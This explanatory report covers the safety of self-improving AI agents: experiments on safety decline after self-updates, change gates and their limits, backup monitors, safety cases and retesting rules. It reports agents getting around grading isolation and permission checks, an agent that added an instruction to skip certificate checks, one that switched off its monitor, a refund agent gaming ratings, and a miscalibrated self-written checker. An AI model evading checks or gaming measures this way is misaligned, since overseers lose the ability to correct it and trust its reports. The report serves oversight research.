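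A change is easiest to undo when nothing else has used it. One of Opus's saved tools, a way of gripping a bowl by its rim, was included in 66 later programs, so an engineer who found a fault in it would have to recheck all 66. Changes that spread from one model to another are harder to trace. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one model can pass a trait to another through training data in which the trait is not visible.

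*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if the current version of a system is faulty and a check rejects every replacement, the faulty version keeps running. Repairs in that study worked better when the editing agent started again from the original version. Restoring the software also doesn't reverse what the agent did in the meantime, such as paying a refund or, in the case of SEAR's robots, wearing through gripper pads during practice.

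### What each method takes for granted

**A capability evaluation assumes that the tested system is the one in use.** On SEAR's 105 hardest tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded 30.1% of the time without a library and 51.9% with one it had built up, using the same weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Opus had written. A tester who ran Sol alone would have underestimated what it could do with another model's files. Evaluators should therefore report which memory, tools and code were present and which of them the system can change.

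A rising score doesn't prove that an agent has learned. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may have had more attempts, more time, familiar tasks, information that a real robot would lack, or luck. To separate learning from repeated attempts, they compared one long session with the best of three short ones. On the hardest tasks, the best short session scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher than the long one for two of the five models, and much lower for the other three.

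A risk model assumes stable parameters and a fixed list of failures. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, let three small language models train themselves for 500 steps, using two methods. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests before training and about 70–75% afterwards. If a risk model assumes that 2% of harmful requests succeed, and the true figure rises to 28% while the other factors stay the same, the harm added by the AI is 14 times the estimate. The training data contained no harmful lessons, so an analyst who checked only the data would have had no warning.

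A system that changes itself can also develop new failures that nobody had a reason to list. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another. They planted tasks involving websites whose security certificates would fail a normal check, and the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

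**Safeguard tests rely on the safeguard staying out of the system's reach.** SEAR graded each robot program in a separate container, which held test scenes the agent was not supposed to see. Agents still got around this separation, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The damage would be wider if the agent also weakened the procedure for approving new skills, because every later change would then face a weaker check. Replacing the underlying model can also matter, even if no safeguard is touched. *Masked Erosion* (2026) likens this to a common-cause failure, since several overlapping safeguards may depend on how the old model behaved.

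Testers can check this assumption by listing the files, accounts and services that each safeguard depends on, then seeing whether the agent can write to any of them.

**Intelligence analysts assume that change is slow enough to observe.** They watch chips, power, staff and released models. None of these would have revealed Sol's gain of nearly 14 points from Opus's library, a folder of files. A stolen copy of the system might mislead them too, because two runs of one DeepSeek model with the same setup finished 20.9 points apart. The field also moves quickly. Wang and colleagues' October paper lists seven more self-improving robot systems released since mid-September. Training a much larger model still takes a great deal of computing power, so analysts still have some signs to watch, but they can no longer treat a model's release as the last important change to it.

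### Experiments on safety after self-updates

Zhao and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled experiments. They built agents on seven language models and let them store lessons only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how many succeeded, before and after the lessons were available. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, in case longer inputs were the cause:

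| Model and setting | Harmful tasks completed, no lessons | With lessons | With extra text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, web | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, household | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |

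The extra text made little difference, so the content of the lessons was probably responsible. A memory of completed tasks contains many examples of carrying out a task and few of refusing one. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe. In some cases, though, the lessons only fixed a formatting problem that had stopped the agent from finishing a harmful task. Such fixes accounted for 39% of the household cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned unsafe, and they reflect greater ability more than reduced caution.

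In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. After the agent had spent three rounds drawing strategies from its own past work, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another test, software that searched for better ways of organising a coding task arrived at a method that generated three answers and combined them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

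Agents that operate a computer through its screen can also become less safe when they update themselves. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one such agent, SEAgent, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before training itself and 55.3% afterwards. The survey found reports of safety declining after changes to models, memory, tools and workflows. SEAgent was the only screen-based case, and the others involved text or code. Researchers who study this problem are looking for failures, so the published cases probably overstate how often self-updating makes an agent less safe.

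*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-updating agent with an identical one that could not update. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of 48 task sequences began with ordinary jobs, during which the self-updating agent could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off updating and gave both agents the same safety tests. In the failures they found, an update that had helped earlier did harm in a different situation, for example by leading the agent to disclose access details that the recipient did not need.

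The unchanged agents stayed safe in these cases, but the researchers had rewritten the tasks up to five times to find cases where the updated agent failed and the unchanged one did not. The results therefore show that self-updates can cause such failures, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

Goals can persist in the same way. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers gave an agent one goal in a simulation, then changed its standing instructions to the opposite goal and kept the earlier history. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The researchers could not tell whether the models had overlooked the new instructions or had followed the history instead. The agents had not edited anything, but an agent that stores its history in memory could similarly carry an outdated goal into later work.

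### A checker that was wrong 91% of the time

In one part of the SEAR experiments, agents practised without a judge, so they had to decide for themselves whether each attempt had succeeded. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a checker for whether the robot had put an object in the right place and tuned it on 16 attempts, three of which had failed. Nothing had moved in any of those three, so a checker that only detected movement would have got all 16 right.

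The checker passed 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The robot stopped once the checker reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent also saved the checker's verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run succeeded on 4.6% of its final tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but no checker.

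This was one run in three, and runs without such a mistake also varied a lot. But checks that agents write for themselves have failed elsewhere. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), 16 programs with built-in checks each failed under seven different changes, for a total of 112 failures. The programs' own checks missed 95% of these, and a general monitor missed 62%. The miss rate depends heavily on the task, as the checks missed about half the failures in one video game and very few in another.

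### When safety held or improved

Some self-updating systems have become more reliable. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes automatic checkers that grade agents' work on a computer. The researchers compared the checkers with a separate reference evaluation on 450 simple tasks, found 76 checker errors and let the system repair itself. It fixed 68, 47 of them on the first try, and agreement with human judges rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a similar rise, from 81% to 89% over four rounds, in a manual review of 400 runs.

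In *OpenComputer*, something outside the system could show that a checker was wrong. The SEAR agent had only its own checker, and nothing required it to retest a saved lesson. An assessor of a self-updating system should therefore ask what evidence could contradict it and whether the system can influence that evidence. However, these studies measured the accuracy of checkers, not whether an agent refused harmful requests.

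Training methods can also protect refusals. Liu and colleagues found the internal features that drove refusals in their three models, less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. They report that the models kept much more of their safety with little loss of ability. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the method would work on a frontier model. The method also relies on the same features continuing to control refusals as the model changes.

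Simpler fixes have only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

### One agent from a passed test to an untested failure

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of work by a customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten queries. Its results stayed stable through round 50.

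Between rounds 50 and 60, a customer made an unreasonable request for a refund. The agent paid it and received a high rating. According to the logs, it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and at round 60 its safety score collapsed. One interaction with a satisfied customer was enough to cause this, without any attack on the agent or change to its weights.

The researchers caught the change because they kept testing. If a company had tested the agent only before release, its results would have been accurate then but would not have applied after the agent changed. Its test might also have missed the new behaviour. A sensible test of a refund policy would check whether the agent turns down unjustified requests, but in Shao and colleagues' illustration of this failure, the agent offers refunds to customers who haven't asked for one.

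Even frequent tests can miss a decline if each test is small. By the calculation used earlier for filters, an agent that passes all ten queries could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, so some early decline could have gone unseen before round 60.

### States, updates, trajectories and lineages

Gong and colleagues propose assessing a self-changing system at four levels. The last column applies each to the refund agent:

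| Level | What assessors measure | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The rate of each kind of harm in one version, on stated tasks with a stated judge | Unjustified refunds in 200 test conversations at round 50 |
| Update | The difference that one accepted change makes, with the same tasks and judge | The same conversations before and after the agent stored the rating |
| Trajectory | Rates over many updates, the highest rate, the time to failure and the time to recover | The round at which refunds first went wrong, and how many rounds a repair took |
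| Lineage | Which notes, tools and later systems inherited the fault, through how many steps and how soon | The results for every other agent that copied its memory |

Ordinary evaluations already measure a system's state. Assessing the other levels requires saved versions, records of which system came from which, and tests of systems that may seem unrelated. Gong and colleagues want assessors who map a lineage to distinguish descendants that passed a test from those that nobody has tested. They also want rates and totals reported separately, because an agent that handles ten times as many customers will cause more incidents even if it is no less safe.

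To find out whether self-change caused a decline, assessors can run two copies from the same starting point and freeze one of them. If g is the measured risk, the effect of updating after h rounds is

Γ = E[g(updating copy) − g(frozen copy)]

where E is the average over repeated runs. With invented numbers, suppose both copies start with a 2% rate of unjustified refunds. After 50 rounds, the updating copy has a rate of 12% and the frozen copy 5%, because customers have become pushier. Updating accounts for 7 percentage points of the rise, and the change in customers for the other 3. A simple before-and-after test would have blamed the updates for all 10.

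The judge has to stay the same too. If a stricter judge replaces the old one at round 50, the measured rate may jump even if the agent hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues suggest scoring the same saved versions with both judges to see how much of the jump came from the change of judge. To test a repair, they suggest removing the source of the fault, checking for leftover effects, and letting the agent resume updating to see whether the fault returns.

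The proposal fits the evidence well, because no single state before round 60 would have revealed the coming collapse. But it is assembled from many studies, and nobody has shown that all four levels can work together on a large deployed system. If a company gives each of a million customers an agent with its own memory, it has a million trajectories and can test only a sample. The levels also cannot reveal a failure that no test looks for. Pu and colleagues found that research on systems that revise their own improvement methods has concentrated on gains in ability, with less joint evidence on whether limits survive and whether people can still intervene.

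### Is this just software updating done faster?

Software companies already change products after testing them, sometimes several times a day. They keep old versions, run automatic tests and release changes to a few users first. On this view, the same practices are enough for a self-updating agent, without any new theory.

The argument holds well for tools and code around a model when engineers control the tests and the saved versions. Luo and colleagues note that digital systems can often restore an earlier snapshot. Ordinary updates have the same limits. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand.

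A familiar review process can become ineffective when changes come too quickly. If 100 agents each make one change a day and reviewers can check only 20 a day, 800 unreviewed changes will have built up after ten days, all already in use. A company can limit how many changes take effect, but it then loses some of the benefit of self-updating. A later section covers how to check changes before they take effect.

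The comparison with software updates is weaker when a system changes its own memory or weights. A programmer usually knows what an update is meant to do, and most users receive the same version. The refund agent changed because of one conversation, and another copy with different customers would have learned something else. Nobody can read a change in weights line by line as they would a change in code, so a company has to infer the effects from tests.

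Developers can assume that an ordinary program cannot rewrite their release process, but this assumption fails when an agent can alter the process that approves its changes. Pu and colleagues point out that revising the improvement method can invalidate earlier checks, and that an agent able to edit the procedures for auditing or restoring old versions could undermine oversight of all later changes. Developers can keep an agent from altering the approval process by storing the tests, logs and old versions where it has no permission to write.

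## Can each change be checked before it takes effect?

Storing tests where an agent cannot edit them prevents the agent from altering them, but a test can still give the wrong answer. A change gate is a check that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. It might be a set of tests, a second AI model, a human reviewer or a mathematical proof. A system that changes itself may go through its gate thousands of times, so an error rate that looks harmless for one decision may be far too high across all of them.

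### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose a system proposes one change at each step n. If the change is unsafe, the gate wrongly accepts it with probability d(n). If it is safe, the gate rightly accepts it with probability t(n). Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, sets two conditions for a system that stays safe and keeps improving:

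Σ d(n) < ∞ and Σ t(n) = ∞

The gate must wrongly accept only a finite number of changes in total, while the number it rightly accepts must grow without limit. The second condition rules out a gate that avoids mistakes by rejecting nearly everything.

A gate that lets through 0.1% of unsafe changes has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of accepting at least one in 1,000. If its error rate falls as it goes, the total can stay small:

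| Chance of accepting the nth unsafe change | At least one accepted in 1,000 | In a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% divided by n | 0.75% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% divided by n² | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The last row meets the first condition because its errors never add up to more than 0.17%. The middle row fails it because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit, but the risk after a million unsafe proposals is still only 1.4%. A gate can also meet the condition and be useless. If it has a 0.1% chance of accepting each of the first 10,000 unsafe changes and no chance of accepting any after that, its errors have a finite sum, but it will almost certainly accept at least one. A company that knows roughly how many changes its system will make should therefore add up the risk over that number of changes.

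### What a shrinking error rate costs

Someone has to show that the error rate shrinks. By the rule for clean tests given earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 0.1% of unsafe changes requires the gate to reject all of about 3,000 unsafe examples. If the miss rate has to fall as 0.1%/n² at step n, the test requires 300,000 examples at step 10 and 30 million at step 100.

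A statistical gate avoids most of this burden because its error rate can be calculated. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) run the current version and the proposed one on the same fresh tasks, and accept the new version only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. They set a total error budget, such as 5%, and give the kth test 0.05/(k(k + 1)) of error. These shares (2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on) add up to 5%, so the chance that the system ever accepts a change that brings no improvement stays below 5%, however many changes it proposes.

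For scores between 0 and 1, this many tasks are enough to detect a true improvement of μ:

N = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here α is the test's share of the error budget and β is the chance of missing a real improvement. With β at 20% and an improvement of 5 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Test | Error allowed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 8,100 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 13,100 |
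| 100th | 0.0005% | 18,200 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 23,100 |

The thousandth test requires less than three times as many tasks as the first, but halving the size of the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of tasks. Detecting a gain of half a point takes about 814,000 tasks on the first test alone, so a mature system that improves in small steps would have to run very large tests or reject most of its real gains.

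Many self-improving agents use much weaker checks. HarnessX and Self-Harness, for example, look for cases where the new version does worse than the old one, according to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026). Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a system that tuned a numerical calculation. In 76.5% of the runs, a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

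The 5% guarantee holds only if the tasks are fresh, the score never changes and the system can't touch the evaluator. It also covers only what the score measures. A gate that scores a customer-service agent on customers' ratings could approve every step of the decline into unjustified refunds described earlier. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) applies a similar error budget to coding agents and freezes the underlying model, so the agent can change only a small add-on and the software around it. On 52 programming tasks, the full system solved four more than a control version when both used one model, and five more when both used another. Wu and colleagues point out that the safety of the whole combination remains unproved.

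### Safeguards that disappear without a trace

A check can approve a change that removes a redundant safeguard, because tests seldom measure redundancy. *Masked Erosion* describes experiments on an assistant that held several people's login details. It had overlapping written rules, including one to label who owns each login and another to check the login against the user's own. With one AI model, either of these two rules was enough to prevent misuse, so deleting the other changed almost nothing that a test could detect.

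The researchers ran 411 improvement loops, most of which proposed deleting one safeguard in each round. In one loop, the gate checked for harm on every trap task in its batch and still accepted three deletions in a row. The final assistant misused logins in 2.5% of tests with the original model and 57.5% with a weaker one.

Larger tests sometimes made the problem worse. When one safeguard lowered the agent's task success by about 15 percentage points, gates that used 20 tasks kept the protection in all six runs, but gates that used 40 tasks lost it in all six. This is because a larger test is better at detecting that the agent gets more done without the safeguard. Requiring statistically significant gains stopped deletions that passed by luck, cutting the share accepted from 48% to 4% where the safeguards barely lowered task success.

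These loops were stress tests, since a program proposed the deletions. In the 18 loops where a language model rewrote the text freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but it did relax the checks inside the safeguards. Two remedies preserved the spare protection. One barred changes to the safety text. The other accepted a change only if the remaining safeguards still worked when each was removed in turn.

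### Gates that judge a change by how it looks

Running thousands of tests on every change is slow, so a developer may prefer a classifier, a program that has learned to sort changes into safe and unsafe from their features. Scrivens proved a limit on such gates. Suppose the gate gives each change a suspicion score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves. To let in fewer unsafe changes, the gate has to set a stricter cut-off, which also shuts out safe ones. The best possible gate does this well if the curves are one or four standard deviations apart:

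| Step | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted, curves 1 apart | Curves 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 12% |

When the curves are one apart, this gate would accept, on average, well under one safe change in total, however long it runs. When they are four apart, it would accept about 60 of the first 1,000 safe changes, and improvement would then slow towards a halt. Scrivens shows that the same happens with any classifier applied to curves that overlap like this if its error rate falls as 1/n² or similarly.

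Scrivens then tried 18 classifiers on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using a neural network with 240 parameters. All of them failed. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes, and another rejected every change after step 42.

The proposed changes in these experiments were small random adjustments to the numbers, and the classifiers never saw how the changed robot moved. When Scrivens gave three other methods full simulations of each change, two of them accepted nothing unsafe. The limit therefore applies to guessing from appearances, and we can conclude much less from it about testing behaviour. Real updates vary in how well they fit the assumption. A reviewer can easily spot an edit that deletes a log, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, lessons from harmless tasks made agents less safe, and those lessons would look much like any others. Scrivens produced both the theorem and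 the experiments alone, and no independent group appears to have checked either.

As an alternative, Scrivens proposes a proof based on distance. If the robot's path clears every obstacle by a margin m, and changing the network by a distance x moves the path by at most L × x, then any change smaller than m/L is safe. With a margin of 0.326 and L estimated cautiously at 44.57, the limit is 0.0073. The gate accepted 500 changes in a row without an error, but they were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. A typical change of the original size would have been about 20 times the limit. Once the accumulated changes reach the limit, the system can verify the updated network and start again from there.

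Scrivens also tried this on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and detected no violations in 200 training steps. For a model of that size, however, L was only an estimate, and a conversation has no measurable distance to an obstacle. A stricter set of 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that a simpler safety check had missed, so a count of zero depends heavily on the check used.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cautions that proofs apply to fully specified rules, which the real world rarely fits. Proofs work better for narrow claims about software, such as that no action can bypass a permission check. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an agent system whose developers had a computer check this property exhaustively on a simplified model of the software. They also tested the checker on deliberately broken versions to make sure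 it could reject them. This precaution takes little effort, and any release gate could include it.

### Updates that depend on the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit that applies to every automatic gate, however it works. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any gate that always reaches a verdict.
2. Write an update that runs the gate on itself.
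3. Make the update behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

Both verdicts are wrong, so no automatic gate can reject every bad update and also accept every good one. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the proof uses classical methods and is close to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. They also published Lean versions of the three main theorems. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof, so a mistake in the logic is unlikely. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses other classical theorems to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI system infallibly, completely and in a practical time.

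These limits matter less in practice than they may seem to. The theorem shows that a troublesome update exists for every gate, but an agent would still have to find it. A gate can also avoid every bad update by rejecting some good ones, which is usually worth doing. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only until it passes is a more realistic worry, because it doesn't need to know how the gate works.

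Guarantees are possible again if the gate checks a finite list of updates against a limited test, such as performance within a set time, because it can test every update. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true performance falls. For example, each update to a customer-service agent could make it slightly better in ten-minute test conversations and slightly worse in longer ones.

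### Can a system prove that its successor is trustworthy?

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to this kind of self-trust in 2013. It arises as follows:

1. An agent acts only when it can prove, using a set of logical rules T, that the action is safe.
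2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same policy and uses the same rules.
3. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general proof that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. That would amount to T proving that its own proofs about safety are reliable. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S.
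5. The agent can therefore vouch only for actions it has already proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to make new decisions.

The agent can trust a successor that uses weaker rules, because T may be strong enough to prove those rules reliable. But then each generation has to reason with weaker rules than the one before, until some descendant can prove too little to be useful. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that carelessly loosening the requirements could lead an agent to put off an important task forever, because each version would be satisfied that a later one would do it. They offered only partial solutions.

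The obstacle applies to a system that demands logical proof that its equal is generally reliable. People, or a separate checker with stronger rules, can still examine the successor, and anyone can still use statistical evidence. Wu and colleagues designed their gate as a weaker but workable replacement for Schmidhuber's proofs. The obstacle is still a good reason to put the checker outside the system.

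### Medical software with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some AI updates before they are written. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new review before making a significant change to it. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any update that follows it.

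Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a separate set of scans and wrongly flags no more than 15% of healthy patients. The company could then retrain the software every month without a new review, but the plan would not cover teaching it to find tumours.

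Small losses can add up even if every update follows the rules. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jean Feng and colleagues, who studied this problem in medical prediction models and called it "bio-creep". If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, 20 updates could lower performance by 20 points without failing any check. Also comparing each version with the original prevents this.

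The approach works for a stroke detector because the detector has one intended use. A general-purpose agent has thousands, so nobody could list its permitted changes or set a pass mark for each job. A company could still write such a plan for an agent with a narrow task, such as the refund agent. The plan might allow new wording and product information but require a person's approval for any change that affects who gets money back.

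### A simple backup that can take over

Aircraft engineers sometimes let a complex controller run without proving that it is always safe. In a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a monitor tracks the aircraft's state. If the complex controller brings the aircraft too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a simpler, thoroughly verified controller. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle, since its backup control software used well-tried methods from the older 747.

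The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, its backup needs 300 metres to pull out, and the monitor takes half a second to react. The monitor has to start reacting at least 350 metres above the ground. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use this principle in a system that flies the aircraft away from the ground if the pilot doesn't. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

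This design is attractive for self-changing systems because safety depends on the monitor and the backup, which stay fixed, so the complex controller can change as often as its developers like. An agent that handles payments could have a monitor that blocks any transfer above a limit and a backup that does nothing except call a person.

But nobody has a measure of danger for code or advice comparable to the height and speed that engineers can use for an aircraft. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, for instance if the agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records. The design also assumes that the controller can't switch off the monitor, but one of OpenAI's agents did.

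### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case usually describes a system as it was when the case was written. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed in 2015 that operators keep revising the case with data from the system in use, and Carmen Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. The developer attaches a measurement to each important claim and sets the level at which the claim no longer holds.

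Suppose a safety case claims that a filter misses no more than 1% of dangerous requests. Reviewers later check 500 dangerous requests from real use and find that 12 got through. If the claim were true, 12 or more misses would occur only about once in 200 such checks. The developer should withdraw the claim and re-examine every conclusion that depended on it, such as the decision to offer the model to anonymous users.

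Each of these methods works only for the things that someone has fixed beforehand:

| Method | Fixed in advance | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|
| Change control plan | Permitted changes, tests and pass marks | New uses, and harms that the tests don't measure |
| Monitor and backup | Safe limits, the switching rule and the backup | Dangers that the monitor can't sense, and changes to the monitor |
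| Updated safety case | Claims, measurements and the level at which each claim fails | Harms that nobody measures or reports |

Updating a safety case with data from ordinary use works least well for rare events, such as the Nimrod fire, because the data will contain few of them.

### Building a gate for an AI agent

The system must not be able to change the checker, the tests or the logs. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends protecting permission limits in the same way, and Wu and colleagues also protect the record of the error budget. Developers who change the checker need to justify that change separately, because approval under the old rules doesn't cover new ones. Gong and colleagues also want changes to the evaluator and to the procedure that produces updates to be tracked as part of the system.

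Whoever proposes a change should not also approve it. A second copy of the same model is a poor reviewer because it would probably miss the same problems. An agent that gains a new ability should not automatically get permission to use it. For example, an agent might write a tool that makes bank transfers, but a person would still decide whether the tool gets access to an account. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, for limited periods.

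A record of every change lets reviewers see what changed and why the gate accepted it, which Pu and colleagues consider necessary for human oversight. The record should include rejected proposals, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad change will pass. If a gate wrongly passes 5% of worthless changes, an agent that submits the same worthless change 20 times, with fresh tests each time, has a 64% chance of getting it accepted. Wu and colleagues therefore count failed and interrupted tests against the error budget, and warn that restarting the system must not reset the total.

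Restoring an old version doesn't repair an object that a robot has damaged, as Luo and colleagues note, so spending limits, physical barriers and human approval have to cover such cases. A daily spending limit also makes the largest possible loss easy to calculate. If an agent can pay out at most $1,000 a day and the company would notice a fault within ten days, one bad update can lose at most $10,000 in payments. If noticing the fault took 68 days, as it did at OpenAI in 2026, the maximum would be $68,000.

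Rerunning every test after every small edit would be too expensive for most companies, so they need to decide in advance which events call for a full retest:

| Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|
| New weights or a different underlying model | Safeguards that overlapped under the old model may all fail under the new one |
| A new tool, permission or source of data | The system can do things that earlier tests left out |
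| A change to the gate, the tests or the logs | Earlier approvals relied on the old versions |
| A set number of small changes | Small losses add up |
| A set period without a full test | Users and attackers change even if the system doesn't |
| An incident or a failed claim in the safety case | An assumption behind the earlier tests may be wrong |

The retest should compare the current system with the version that people originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

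### Retesting rules for frontier models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains the most detailed public rules. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they set themselves, such as stages of training or the addition of new tools. They must also update their safety report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after a model gets further training or new tools, or after a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

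California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial and explain their method in a published framework. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, which it has since rewritten, was more specific. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements.

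These rules suit models that change through large, deliberate updates by their developers. The European code could cover self-change, since its list includes any material change in a model's abilities, but it doesn't specify how many small changes together count as material. Under European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. An agent that rewrites its own memory every night would stay far below that threshold.

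## How can outsiders tell whether AI is speeding up its own development?

The European code's six-monthly updates may not be frequent enough if models improve quickly or if the pace of improvement is rising. The pace could rise if AI systems do more of the research that produces new models.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 89 days for models since 2024.

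| Horizon doubles every | Growth during a 30-day review | Horizon six months ago, as a share of today's | Time for the horizon to grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10% | 55% | 125 days |
| 4 months | 19% | 35% | 71 days |
| 89 days | 26% | 24% | 52 days |

If the horizon doubles every four months, a six-month-old assessment covers a system with about a third of today's horizon. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows by about a quarter during a 30-day review. A regulator that wanted a new test each time the horizon grew by half would need one about every ten weeks at the four-month rate, and a 30-day review would take up about four of those weeks.

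The chance of completing any one task rises less than these ratios suggest. On the curve that METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 33% chance of completing a job that takes a skilled person 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, after six months it would be 34 hours and the chance would be 48%.

The table also assumes a steady rate. If AI sped up research enough to cut the doubling time from four months to two, the horizon would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. A testing schedule based on the old trend would then be far too slow, so assessors need a way to notice a change of pace.

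### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their own research:

| Measure | What it counts | Who measures it | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Lines merged into the company's code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code per engineer | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
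| R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Anthropic | 26% (August 2026), from under 1% in February |
| "Research intern" | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI | Reached (September 2026) |
| Agent workdays | Agents' working time per workday of human research staff | OpenAI | 3.1 (August 2026) |
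| Fixed engineering task | How much faster a model can make a small training program run | Anthropic | 52 times (April 2026), from 3 times in May 2025 |

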